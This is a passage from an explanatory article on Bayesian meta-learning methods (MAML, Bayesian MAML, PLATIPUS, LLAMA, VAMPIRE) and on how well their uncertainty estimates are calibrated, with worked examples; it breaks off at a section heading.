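# Uncertainty Estimates from Bayesian Meta-Learners: Calibration, Ambiguous Tasks, Safety, Active Learning and Exploration

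## What is a meta-learner uncertain about?

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on many related problems so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. An ordinary image classifier needs many labelled photographs of every kind of object it has to recognise. A meta-learner trains on thousands of small recognition problems, each with its own objects, and can then recognise a new kind of object from perhaps one to five labelled photographs. Researchers call this few-shot learning. The same approach works for regression, where a model trained on many curves from one family can estimate a new curve from a few of its points.

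A Bayesian meta-learner expresses its uncertainty as a probability distribution over answers. The distribution should be wide when the few examples it is given leave several explanations open, as they often do, and narrow otherwise. The best-known methods date from 2018. Bayesian MAML and Probabilistic MAML fit several models to the same few examples and use disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty. Neural processes output the distribution directly, with no fitting step for the new problem. The hoped-for uses of these methods included medicine, choosing which data to label, and guiding agents that learn by trial and error. Whether the distributions are good enough for these uses has to be tested, but it helps to settle first what they are distributions over.

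### Tasks, context sets and MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the method that most of this work extends, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML uses whole tasks the way ordinary training uses single examples. A task is one learning problem from a family of related problems. For example, a task might be to tell five particular animals apart or to predict the height of one particular sine wave.

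Each task's data is split into a context set, the few labelled examples from which the model may learn the task, and a target set, the points it must then predict. (Many authors call these the support and query sets, or the training and test sets.) A "5-way 1-shot" classification task has a context set of five images, one from each of five classes. During meta-training, the target labels are also available, and the model learns from its errors in predicting them. For a new task after meta-training, only the context labels are available.

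MAML learns one set of starting weights for all tasks, θ, the meta-parameters. For task i, with context set Cᵢ and target set Tᵢ, a gradient step on the context set turns θ into task parameters φᵢ:

φᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ; Cᵢ)

Here L is the loss, such as squared error or negative log-likelihood, and α is a step size. This is the inner step, and MAML may take several of them. The outer step then changes the starting weights, with its own step size β:

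θ ← θ − β ∇θ Σᵢ L(φᵢ; Tᵢ)

The outer loss depends on the adapted weights φᵢ, but the outer step updates the starting weights θ. The starting weights therefore have a low outer loss if the model performs well after adaptation, even if it performs badly before. Since φᵢ contains a gradient, the outer step differentiates through a gradient, which requires an extra backward pass. The procedure works with any architecture, as long as the model has weights and a loss smooth enough for gradient descent.

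In a family of sine waves, θ captures what all the waves share, and φ captures the amplitude and phase of one wave. MAML returns a single φ for a new task, and thus a single curve or classifier. *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018) illustrates this limitation with a toy problem. Each task is to classify points in the plane as inside or outside a circle of unknown centre and radius, and the context set is one point inside the circle. Many circles contain that point, but MAML returns only one, of about average size.

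### The hierarchical model behind it

A hierarchical Bayesian model shows what a more complete answer would include. In this model, data are generated in two stages. Each task's parameters φ are first drawn from a prior p(φ | θ), which is defined by the meta-parameters θ, and φ then generates the task's data. Tasks are related only through θ, so once θ is fixed, the data from one sine wave carry no information about another.

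Meta-training is then the estimation of θ, and one can do it by choosing the θ that makes the data of all training tasks most probable:

p(all data | θ) = ∏ᵢ ∫ p(Dᵢ | φᵢ) p(φᵢ | θ) dφᵢ

where Dᵢ is the data of task i. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the data supply the prior. A good θ narrows the search for φ. In the notation of the lecture slides for Stanford's course on the subject, CS 330's *Bayesian Meta-Learning*, the entropy of p(φ | θ), a measure of its spread, is lower than that of p(φ). The slides also pose the limiting case as an exercise: if that entropy were zero, θ would fix φ completely, all tasks would be the same task, and a context set would have nothing to add.

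For a new task with context set C, Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence:

p(φ | C, θ) ∝ p(C | φ) p(φ | θ)

The prediction for a target input x averages over every φ in proportion to this posterior probability:

p(y | x, C, θ) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | C, θ) dφ

This is the posterior predictive distribution. It is narrow when every φ that fits the context set predicts much the same y at x, and wide when the predictions scatter. For simple models the integral has an exact solution. For a neural network, φ may have millions of components and the integral cannot be computed exactly, so every method in this field approximates it.

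### MAML as a point estimate

MAML makes the cheapest approximation. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that it amounts to empirical Bayes with one value φ̂, the result of the inner gradient steps, in place of the whole posterior:

p(y | x, C, θ) ≈ p(y | x, φ̂)

Stopping gradient descent after a few steps acts as a prior. If gradient descent on five data points ran to convergence, it would fit them as closely as the network can, regardless of where it started. After one or two steps, φ̂ is a compromise between fitting the context set and staying near θ, as it would be under a prior centred on θ. For linear regression with squared error, Grant and colleagues make this exact using a 1996 theorem by Reginaldo Santos. Taking k steps from θ gives the φ that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the distance from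 θ. That φ is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable value, under a Gaussian prior with mean θ. The prior's covariance depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs in the context set.

The correspondence is looser in a nonlinear network, where φ̂ is a mode of some implicit posterior, though not necessarily the highest one, and the prior has no explicit formula. In their paper on Probabilistic MAML, Finn and colleagues call the approximation crude but argue that the implicit prior can work better in practice than a simple explicit Gaussian.

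A point estimate gives the location of the posterior but not its width. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation may be inaccurate when the posterior has no sharp peak, and we should least expect a sharp peak when the context set has only one or five examples. In *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2018) also describe MAML as the special case in which all the posterior probability is on one point, and argue that learning from few examples inherently involves a good deal of uncertainty.

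A MAML classifier still assigns a probability to each class, and a MAML regressor can output a mean and a variance. Because the outer loss penalises confident errors on target sets, training can make these predictions less confident where the network is likely to be wrong. However, according to the CS 330 slides, a network that only outputs a separate distribution for each y does not represent uncertainty about the underlying function, and so does not capture how its errors at different inputs are related. Its estimates also tend to be poorly calibrated, according to the same slides, meaning that the stated probabilities do not match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

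Grant and colleagues tried to represent some of the missing uncertainty with an extension of MAML called LLAMA. It uses the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around φ̂ whose spread depends on how sharply the loss curves there. On sine waves with ten context points, curves sampled from this Gaussian were all sinusoidal, and they spread out more when the points were uninformative. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a plot. On *mini*ImageNet, a standard few-shot image benchmark, LLAMA reached 49.40% accuracy against 48.70% for MAML, with confidence intervals of about 1.8 points on each, so the difference could be noise. Accuracy is also a poor measure of uncertainty. LLAMA still predicts with a point estimate, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they assume the predictive distribution is narrow enough for this to suffice.

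### Noise, the task and the prior

Uncertainty enters the hierarchical model in three places. Aleatoric uncertainty is the noise in the outcomes that remains even when φ is known, such as measurement error. It is represented by p(y | x, φ), and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about φ. It is represented by the width of p(φ | C, θ) and shrinks as the context set grows.

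The remaining doubt concerns θ. The posterior predictive distribution above takes θ as given, but θ is itself an estimate from a finite number of training tasks. A fully Bayesian treatment would average over it as well. With M for the data of all the meta-training tasks:

p(y | x, C, M) = ∫∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | C, θ) p(θ | M, C) dφ dθ

With a hundred thousand training tasks, p(θ | M, C) is likely to be so narrow that averaging over θ changes the predictions little, but with twenty tasks it may change them a great deal. More examples of the new task then help only indirectly, because improving the estimate of θ takes more tasks. Empirical Bayes leaves out this uncertainty because it uses a single θ.

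A meta-learner that has seen too few tasks can fit itself to the particular functions in training, which the CS 330 slides call "meta-overfitting". Kim and colleagues explain how this happens in MAML-like methods. The inner loop takes only a few steps, so most of the fitting happens in the starting weights θ, and in a large network these can overfit the target sets of the training tasks. Better inference about the task parameters φ does not prevent this, because the overfitting is in θ. The workshop paper *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* also warns that in real use a new task may be only weakly related to the training tasks. Even a precise estimate of θ may then describe the wrong family of tasks.

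The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less firm than the formulas suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that it is a modelling convention, not an intrinsic property of the data. For example, if blood pressure varies with the time of day, the variation counts as noise for a model that does not receive the time as an input, but a model that does can learn how it affects each patient.

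### Splitting the uncertainty with entropy

Given a model, there is a standard way to measure the parts. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has zero. For a meta-learner with θ fixed, the split reads:

H[p(y | x, C, θ)] − E[H[p(y | x, φ)]] = I(y; φ | x, C, θ)

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty. The second is the entropy of the prediction under each φ, averaged over the posterior. Each of these predictions treats φ as known, so only noise remains, and the average is the aleatoric part. The difference between the two terms is the mutual information between the outcome and φ, which is the epistemic part.

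*Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives the formula from active learning, the problem of choosing which data to label. It starts from how much the entropy of the posterior over a network's weights should fall, on average, once the label at x is known. This is the mutual information between the weights and the label. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can compute it from the entropies of the predictions instead of the entropy of the weights, which is far harder to estimate. Each network in the paper learned a single problem. In a meta-learner, φ takes the place of the weights.

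They tested the decomposition on a curve whose noise varied along the x axis, with 750 training points in three clumps. The estimated epistemic uncertainty was roughly the inverse of the data density, high in the gaps between the clumps and low inside them, and the noise appeared separately in the aleatoric uncertainty. This is the desired result, though the test had only one input and plenty of data.

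A small calculation shows what the split can and cannot detect. Suppose the question about a new patient has a yes-or-no answer and the posterior contains two equally probable values of φ.

| Probability of "yes" under each φ | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Expected entropy given φ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
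| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |

The averaged prediction is the same in every row. In the top row, one more label would settle which φ is right. In the middle row, both φs predict the same 50/50 outcome. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that using total entropy to choose data directs labelling effort to inputs that are merely noisy.

The bottom row illustrates an objection that Gillis and Trappenberg take from a 2023 paper by Lisa Wimmer and colleagues. The two values of φ favour opposite answers, yet the mutual information is only 0.03 bits because each prediction is diffuse. Critics have proposed measuring the disagreement between pairs of predictions instead, though one popular version, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has no upper limit and can become very large when one model gives an outcome almost no probability. The 0.03 bits is a correct forecast of how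 much one would learn from one more label, but it is too low to alert a doctor that two plausible models favour different diagnoses.

### A worked example

One can do all of this by hand in a simple case. Let each task be a straight line through the origin, y = φx + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The slope φ varies between tasks with prior N(0, 4), and θ is the pair of numbers that defines this prior, mean 0 and variance 4. The context set of a new task contains one point, x = 1, y = 2.

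For Gaussians, precisions (one over the variance) add. The prior contributes 1/4 and the observation contributes x²/1 = 1, so the posterior precision is 1.25 and the posterior variance is 0.8. The posterior mean of the slope is 0.8 × (1 × 2) = 1.6, a little below the slope of 2 estimated from the data point alone, because the prior pulls it towards zero.

At the target input x = 3 the predicted mean is 3 × 1.6 = 4.8. Uncertainty about the slope contributes a variance of 3² × 0.8 = 7.2, which is the epistemic part, and the noise contributes 1, for a total of 8.2. This split of the variance is the regression counterpart of the entropy split. Gillis and Trappenberg give the general form, in which the total variance is the average of the variances that the separate models predict plus the variance of their means. The mutual information between the slope and the target output is ½ ln 8.2, about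 1.05 nats or 1.5 bits.

MAML can reach the same slope. Suppose it starts at θ = 0 and takes one gradient step on half the squared error, with step size 0.8. The gradient at zero is −2, so φ̂ = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is exactly the posterior mean, as the theorem about early stopping implies. (If the context point were at x = 2, the step size would have to be about 0.24 to match the same prior.) The prediction at x = 3 is again 4.8. But a 95% interval based only on the noise variance of 1 runs from 2.8 to 6.8, while the correct interval runs from −0.8 to 10.4. Over all the tasks that could have produced this context point, the narrow interval would contain the true outcome about 51% of the time.

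Training the network to output a variance of 8.2 at x = 3 and 13.8 at x = 4 would repair that interval and make each forecast correct on its own, but the joint forecast would still be wrong if it treated the two errors as independent. If the slope is steeper than 1.6, the outcomes at both inputs tend to be higher than predicted, and under the true model the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the sum of the two outcomes is therefore 41.2, but a forecaster who assumes independence would calculate 22. This matters for planning several steps ahead, which involves adding up correlated errors like these.

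An error in θ can make predictions wrong even when every step of the inference about φ is correct. Suppose meta-training had included few tasks, most of them happened to have shallow slopes, and the prior variance was estimated as 1 instead of 4. The posterior for the slope would then be N(1, 0.5), and the prediction at x = 3 would have mean 3 and variance 5.5. This prediction is both shifted and too confident. The single context point at (1, 2) is plausible under either prior, so it would not reveal the error.

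### Three uses claimed for the estimates

The proposed uses for these uncertainty estimates go back to the 2018 papers. Finn, Xu and Levine give few-shot medical image classification as a safety-critical case where uncertainty would help decide whether to trust the classifier. They also propose using it to tell when more data would help, and they expect it to aid exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, though they state that they did not test this. Kim and colleagues list similar uses: safety-critical applications such as healthcare and self-driving cars, active learning, and "principled/safe exploration".

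Chelsea Finn, an author of the MAML papers, later taught this list in *CS 330* (2023), Stanford's graduate course on multi-task and meta-learning. The slides for its lecture on Bayesian meta-learning give safety-critical few-shot learning, learning to actively learn, and learning to explore as reasons not to rely on point estimates. *Bayesian Meta-Learning Is All You Need*, a blog post based on the course, repeats all three and singles out active learning as having many potential uses in industry. This repetition comes largely from one circle of researchers and should not count as independent confirmation.

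Each use has different requirements for the uncertainty estimates. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs its total uncertainty to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the predictions given a probability of 90% turn out to be correct. Any miscalibration caused by errors in θ therefore matters for this use.

Active learning only needs to rank the candidates for labelling by how much the model would learn from each, and a score that is wrong by a constant factor gives the same ranking. In the worked example, suppose the aim is to predict well at x = 3 and the budget allows one more label. A second label at x = 1 would reduce the epistemic variance at x = 3 from 7.2 to 4.0, while a label at x = 3 would reduce it to 0.9. Someone who wrongly assumed a prior variance of 1 would still choose x = 3.

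An agent that explores also uses epistemic uncertainty, choosing actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and has no reason to seek out noise. For safe control, Depeweg and colleagues instead trained controllers with a penalty on epistemic uncertainty alone, which kept them to situations where the model was likely to be accurate. If epistemic uncertainty is underestimated, an exploring agent misses actions it should try, and a safe controller enters states it should avoid.

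The 2018 experiments tested only some of these claims. Kim and colleagues tested their method on sinusoidal regression, image classification, active learning and reinforcement learning, but mentioned healthcare and driving only as motivation. Finn, Xu and Levine ran one active-learning experiment, on toy curves. Their other experiments used small regression and classification problems, photographs of faces and *mini*ImageNet, but no medical images. They conceded that their method gives a "relatively impoverished estimator of posterior variance", which might estimate uncertainty less well when some tasks are more ambiguous than others.

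## How do Bayesian MAML and Probabilistic MAML get many models from a few examples?

The posterior predictive distribution averages over every φ that fits the context set. For a neural network, a practical approximation is to average over a few models, each with its own weights. MAML produces only one, because its inner steps are deterministic and always reach the same φ̂ from the same θ and context set. Bayesian MAML learns several sets of starting weights and adapts them together. Probabilistic MAML learns a distribution over starting weights, draws from it at random and adapts each draw separately. Three related methods put a Gaussian distribution on the adapted weights instead.

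Disagreement between the models measures epistemic uncertainty well only if they differ by the right amount. Their predictions are overconfident if the models are too similar, and more uncertain than the context set warrants if they differ too much.

### Bayesian MAML and the Stein update

Kim and colleagues keep M copies of the weights, usually 5 or 10, which they call particles. They move the copies with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), a method that Qiang Liu and Dilin Wang published in 2016. For copy number m, one step is

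φᵐ ← φᵐ + ε · (1/M) Σⱼ [ k(φʲ, φᵐ) ∇ log p(φʲ) + ∇ k(φʲ, φᵐ) ]

The sum runs over all M copies, including copy m itself. Both gradients are with respect to φʲ, and ε is a step size. The density p is the posterior given the context set. The update uses only the gradient of log p, so it avoids the integral that makes the posterior hard to compute. The kernel k measures how close two copies are. Kim and colleagues use k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/h), which equals 1 for identical copies and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls.

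The attraction term, k(φʲ, φᵐ) ∇ log p(φʲ), moves copy m towards weights with a higher posterior probability. It combines the gradients of all the copies, and nearby copies count more. The repulsion term, ∇ k(φʲ, φᵐ), pushes copy m away from copy j. Without it, the copies would all climb to a peak of the posterior and stay there. Identical copies don't repel each other and would always move together, so their starting weights must differ. With a single copy, there is no repulsion and the update is ordinary gradient ascent.

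The straight-line task from the worked example, where the posterior for the slope was N(1.6, 0.8), illustrates both terms. Suppose two copies have slopes 0 and 1, with a bandwidth of 1 and a step size of 0.5. The log posterior has gradients 2 and 0.75 at these slopes, so separate gradient steps would bring the copies closer together, and eventually both to 1.6. In the Stein update, the copy at 0 moves up by 0.39 and the copy at 1 moves up by 0.56, so the gap widens from 1 to 1.17.

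After repeated updates, the two copies settle at slopes of about 1.0 and 2.2, with a variance of 0.36, less than half the correct 0.8. With a bandwidth of 10, they settle at about 0.77 and 2.43, with a variance of 0.69. The uncertainty estimate therefore depends on the chosen bandwidth as well as on the data.

This error is worse in large networks. According to *Grassmann Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2022), the influence of the repulsion term drops sharply as the number of dimensions grows, so the update becomes close to plain gradient ascent and the variance can be far too small. This happens because the distance between copies grows with the number of weights. If h stays fixed, the kernel between any two copies is almost zero. If h grows to match, the push on each weight, which is proportional to 1/h, shrinks, while the gradient of log p for that weight does not.

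*ELBOing Stein* (2024) shows the collapse with 20 copies even on a simple target, a standard multivariate Gaussian, and concludes that posteriors with more dimensions need more copies. *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2026) finds that even in the idealised case of infinitely many copies, the convergence guarantee weakens exponentially with dimension unless the target also becomes smoother. The exponential rate depends on a conjecture that the paper's bound is tight. Kim and colleagues used 5 or 10 copies for networks with thousands of weights, and five copies can differ along at most four directions in weight space.

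### The chaser loss

The Stein update replaces MAML's inner step. For the outer step, the simplest choice is to maximise the probability that the adapted copies, taken together, give to the target labels:

log [ (1/M) Σₘ p(T | φᵐ) ]

With one copy, this is exactly MAML. Kim and colleagues describe two problems with the loss. It can be numerically unstable because it multiplies the likelihoods of many target points. More importantly, it does nothing to prevent meta-overfitting in the starting weights.

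Their alternative, the chaser loss, compares two sets of adapted copies. For each training task the algorithm does the following:

1. Take n Stein steps from the M sets of starting weights, using the context set. The results are the "chasers".
2. Take s further Stein steps from the chasers, using the context and target sets together. The results are the "leaders".
3. Pair each chaser with its own leader and add up the squared distances between their weights.
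4. Change the starting weights so as to reduce this total, treating the leaders as fixed.

The leaders are trained on more data and for more steps than the chasers, so they should be closer to the posterior. When the chaser loss is low, a few steps from the starting weights on the context set alone bring the chasers close to the leaders.

Kim and colleagues found that n = s = 1 worked well. With these settings, a leader is its chaser plus one Stein step, so the distance that the loss penalizes is the length of that step. Because the algorithm treats the leader as fixed, reducing this distance moves the chaser along the step. The outer loop therefore adjusts the starting weights by following the Stein update for all of the task's data, whereas MAML follows the gradient of the loss on the target set. The Stein update includes a prior on the weights and the repulsion between copies, so both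 also shape the starting weights.

Kim and colleagues argue that the loss prevents overfitting because the leader converges to the posterior and so keeps a proper level of uncertainty. That describes a leader that has taken many steps, but in their experiments it took one. Its step size was 0.001 for regression and 0.005 for images, compared with 0.01 for the chaser in both cases. They chose the smaller step for regression to keep the leader near the chaser and training stable. A leader this close to the chaser shows which direction the posterior lies in but does not approximate it well.

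### Results with few training tasks

Kim and colleagues compared Bayesian MAML with ensembles of MAML models that had the same architecture and number of copies but did not interact. Their sinusoid test was harder than the one in the original MAML paper because the frequency varied as well as the amplitude and phase, and the data contained noise. The networks trained on 100 or 1,000 tasks, with 5 or 10 context points each. MAML overfitted severely in the settings with the least data, and the ensembles did only slightly better. Bayesian MAML had a lower mean squared error in every setting, and more copies tended to help.

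The result is good evidence that the method resists overfitting when tasks are few. But mean squared error scores only the average prediction, so the result gives little evidence about whether the copies spread out by the right amount. The comparison also changed both the inner update and the outer loss, and neither the sinusoid nor the image test separates their effects.

For *mini*ImageNet, Kim and colleagues saved memory by having all copies share most of the network, a convolutional feature extractor that turns each image into 256 numbers. Each copy has its own final classifier layer, with about 1,300 weights, and the inner steps change only that layer. The copies can therefore weigh the features differently, but they all use the same features. If the extractor discards a detail that separates two new classes, every copy misses it, and comparing their predictions won't reveal the problem.

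On 5-way 1-shot tasks, Bayesian MAML was more accurate than the ensemble with both 5 and 10 copies. When Kim and colleagues cut the number of training tasks from 800,000 to 10,000, the ensemble overfitted easily, while Bayesian MAML still performed well. Ten thousand tasks is still a lot for many applications. At ten images per task, it is enough to use each of the 38,400 training images two or three times. The sinusoid test, with 100 tasks, is closer to the situation of a hospital with records of a hundred patients, for example.

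Accuracy on *mini*ImageNet was slightly lower with 10 copies than with 5. Kim and colleagues suspect that SVGD caused the drop, because it can be sensitive to its kernel settings, and they saw a similar instability in the original SVGD code. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the MAML ensemble's accuracy also fell, and its members do not interact through a kernel. In theory, more copies should represent a posterior better, so the drop is a reason to doubt that the copies behave like posterior samples.

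Bayesian MAML's advantage over plain MAML was small when training tasks were plentiful. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2019), in *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference*, ran Bayesian MAML themselves and measured 49.17 ± 0.87% accuracy on 1-shot *mini*ImageNet, against the published 48.70% for MAML. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of model copies, and the kernel has to compare every pair of them. In one test, their graphics card had room for only 8 copies.

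### What a few Stein steps approximate

One step on a few examples is unlikely to turn five sets of starting weights into a sample from the posterior. Kim and colleagues discuss this objection and answer that they want only the region of the posterior that is useful across tasks. They aim to place the starting weights there. With a large network and a small context set, many weight settings fit the data, but most are useless for other tasks. Infinitely many copies and steps could in theory cover the whole posterior, but this would weaken the effect of the starting weights.

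The Stein update needs an explicit prior to compute the gradient of log p. Kim and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight, with a variance that each copy adjusts. This prior contains nothing from the other tasks, so if the Stein updates ran to convergence, they would give the posterior of a network that had never done any meta-learning. The method stores everything it learns across tasks in the starting weights, which still affect the adapted models because the updates stop early.

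However, the copies do not sample the posterior under the explicit prior, because they stop too soon. The prior that early stopping implies has no formula in a neural network, so the spread of the copies cannot be checked against an explicit distribution. Only tests on new tasks can show whether the spread is right.

Later methods tried to avoid depending on a few gradient steps. *Scalable Bayesian Meta-Learning through Generalized Implicit Gradients* (2023) computes the outer gradient at a local minimum of the task's KL divergence, which measures the gap between the approximate and true posteriors. It uses implicit differentiation, which gets the gradient from conditions that hold at the minimum, without retracing the steps that led there. The inner optimisation can then run for longer, and the meta-parameters still affect its result because they define the prior. *Hypernetwork approach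 to Bayesian MAML* (2022) replaces the gradient steps with a second network that reads the context set and outputs the parameters of the task's posterior. One version outputs a Gaussian, and another can produce distributions of almost any shape.

### Probabilistic MAML: random starting weights

Finn and colleagues' algorithm, PLATIPUS, draws the starting weights θ from a Gaussian distribution before MAML's usual adaptation. For each weight, it learns five numbers: the mean μ of the starting value, a prior variance σ², a second variance v used only in meta-training, and two step sizes, γ_p and γ_q.

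Finn and colleagues first gave both θ and φ approximate posteriors that depended on the context and target labels. This works in meta-training, but the target labels are missing for a new task. They expected separate networks that don't use target labels to work poorly, because those networks would receive no training signal. They therefore kept a distribution over θ only. Given θ, the task parameters φ are a point estimate, as in MAML.

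Meta-training goes through these steps for each task in a batch:

1. Split the task's data into a context set C and a target set T.
2. Compute the gradient of the target loss at the mean, ∇L(μ; T).
3. Draw starting weights θ from q = N(μ − γ_q ∇L(μ; T), v).
4. Adapt them to the context set as MAML does: φ = θ − α ∇L(θ; C).
5. Compute the prior that will be available for a new task, p(θ | C) = N(μ − γ_p ∇L(μ; C), σ²).
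6. Add the target loss of the adapted model, L(φ; T), to the KL divergence from q to p.

After each batch, the outer step changes all five sets of numbers to reduce this total.

The distribution q in step 3 is the "inference network", although it is not a separate network. Its mean is the result of a gradient step on the model's own weights. During meta-training, that gradient is computed from the target labels, whereas p uses only the context set. The KL term in step 6 penalises the difference between q and p, so training pulls them together and draws from p can replace draws from q when the target labels are unavailable.

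Meta-testing is much shorter:

1. Draw θ from p(θ | C).
2. Compute the gradient of the context loss at θ.
3. Adapt: φ = θ − α ∇L(θ; C).

Each repetition gives another model and requires one more MAML adaptation. On toy regression problems where half the tasks were sine waves and half were straight lines, ten sampled models were all recognisable as one or the other. On image tasks that allowed three explanations, the samples covered nearly two on average, while MAML covered one.

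The prior mean in step 5 depends on the context set, whereas in the hierarchical model the context set affects inference about φ but not the prior. Finn and colleagues added this dependence to compensate for the crude point estimate of φ, and found that it often improved performance.

### Why PLATIPUS has one variance for all tasks

The KL term also shows how PLATIPUS learns its spread. For two Gaussians with independent components, the divergence is

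KL(q ‖ p) = ½ Σ [ ln(σ²/v) + (v + (m_q − m_p)²)/σ² − 1 ]

where the sum runs over the weights, and m_q and m_p are the means of q and p for each weight. Training samples come from q, so σ² appears in this term and nowhere else in the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of σ² for each weight: the average over training tasks of v + (m_q − m_p)². If the context set usually predicts where the target labels would move a weight, that weight gets a small variance, and if not, a large one.

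The variance σ² is a sensible average over tasks, but a new task gets the same σ² whether or not its context set is ambiguous. Finn and colleagues say that making the variance depend on the context set might give better results, but they leave to future work how to do this without adding too many parameters.

The spread of the adapted models can still vary, because the inner step moves every draw towards the context data. In one plot of PLATIPUS's predictions, the sampled curves for a task drew closer together as the number of context points grew, even though PLATIPUS had trained only on sets of five. However, how much the spread narrows depends on the inner step size, whereas under Bayes' rule it depends on the evidence.

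The straight-line task with one weight shows the difference. The starting slopes are drawn from a Gaussian, and the inner step size is again 0.8. A context point at x multiplies the distance between any two slopes by 1 − 0.8x². If the starting slopes have the true prior variance of 4, a point at x = 1 gives the adapted slopes a variance of 0.16, but the correct posterior variance is 0.8. A starting variance of 20 would give the correct value at x = 1. For a less informative point at x = 0.5, it would give 12.8 instead of the correct 2.0. The right starting variance for that point is about 3, so no single value suits both points.

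### Gaussians over the adapted weights

The other three methods put the randomness in φ itself. LLAMA, the Laplace extension of MAML by Grant and colleagues, uses the inverse of H, the curvature of the negative log posterior at φ̂, as the covariance of its Gaussian. During meta-training, LLAMA adds ½ log det H to each task's loss, which penalises starting weights that adapt to very sharp minima.

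The number of entries in H is the square of the number of network weights. Grant and colleagues approximate H with K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and stores its curvature as two much smaller matrices. Training on *mini*ImageNet took 9 hours, compared with 5 for MAML.

Grant and colleagues replaced MAML's implicit prior with a Gaussian of fixed precision, 0.001 in the image experiment. With that precision, the adapted weights have a variance of 1,000 in any direction where the context loss is flat, even if the best weights hardly varied in that direction from one training task to the next. Meta-learning therefore has little effect on the posterior's width in the directions that the context set doesn't constrain. They also acknowledge that a single Gaussian is a poor fit to a posterior that is skewed or has several peaks, and suggest using a mixture of Gaussians instead.

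The conference paper *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning*, by Sachin Ravi and Alex Beatson, learns the prior's width as well as its centre. Its meta-parameters are a mean and a variance for every weight, and they serve both as the prior p(φ | θ) and as the starting point for each task's approximate posterior q(φ). The inner loop takes a few gradient steps on

E_q[ −log p(C | φ) ] + KL( q(φ) ‖ p(φ | θ) )

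Each step changes the mean and variance of q, so the spread responds to the context set, unlike in PLATIPUS. An earlier method by Ron Amit and Ron Meir stored a separate q for every training task and handled about ten tasks. Recomputing q from the shared starting point avoids this storage and makes it possible to train on very large numbers of tasks.

The expectation over q is estimated by averaging over random weight samples, which makes the gradients noisy. Ravi and Beatson used five samples in each inner step and two noise-reduction techniques that roughly double the operations in a forward pass. They use a point estimate for θ because there are many more tasks than examples within a task.

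Because every weight has its own variance, the method can learn which weights need to change between tasks. In the network that Ravi and Beatson trained on small colour photographs, many filters in the first layer had a prior standard deviation close to zero, and the standard deviations were larger in later layers. The early layers were in effect shared across tasks, much as in Bayesian MAML's image experiment, where Kim and colleagues chose by hand which layers to share.

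VAMPIRE, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, has the same form of prior and posterior as Ravi and Beatson's method and the same kind of inner loop, but a different outer loss. Ravi and Beatson's outer loss includes the context set, the target set and the KL term, and so bounds the probability of all the data. VAMPIRE's includes only the expected log-likelihood of the target set, which is closer to the aim of predicting new points. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that using the context set again in the outer loss leads to overfitting. Each paper reports that its method was better calibrated than most or all of the rivals it tested.

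| Method | Where the randomness sits | Shape of the distribution | How the spread responds to the context set | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian MAML | None after training: M learned sets of starting weights | M points, in any arrangement | Through the joint Stein steps | Memory grows with M, kernel computation with M² |
| PLATIPUS | Starting weights | Gaussian before adaptation, any shape after it | Only through the inner steps, since σ² is the same for all tasks | Five learned numbers per weight; one adaptation per sampled model |
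| LLAMA | Adapted weights | One Gaussian per task, with correlations within a layer | Through the curvature, with a prior width set by hand | Curvature estimates |
| Amortised Bayesian meta-learning | Adapted weights | One Gaussian per task, weights independent | Inner steps change mean and variance | Two learned numbers per weight; several weight samples per inner step |
| VAMPIRE | Adapted weights | One Gaussian per task, weights independent | Inner steps change mean and variance | Two learned numbers per weight; several weight samples per inner step |

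Treating the weights as independent understates their variance when they are correlated in the true posterior. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, as they might if raising one can compensate for lowering the other. The independent Gaussian that minimises the KL divergence used by these methods gives each weight a variance of only 0.19. With enough copies, Bayesian MAML can represent such a correlation, as well as several separate peaks.

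Accuracy does not separate these designs clearly. On 1-shot *mini*ImageNet, Finn and colleagues reported 50.13% ± 1.86 points for PLATIPUS, which overlaps with the interval for MAML, and they noted that the benchmark contains little ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues reported 51.54% for VAMPIRE and listed 45.00% for Ravi and Beatson's method. The 45% comes from a different set-up, with more target images per task, in which Ravi and Beatson measured 47.0% for MAML and 47.8% for PLATIPUS. Their method was therefore about two points less accurate than MAML, rather than the roughly four points implied by Nguyen and colleagues' table.

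### The weight on the KL term

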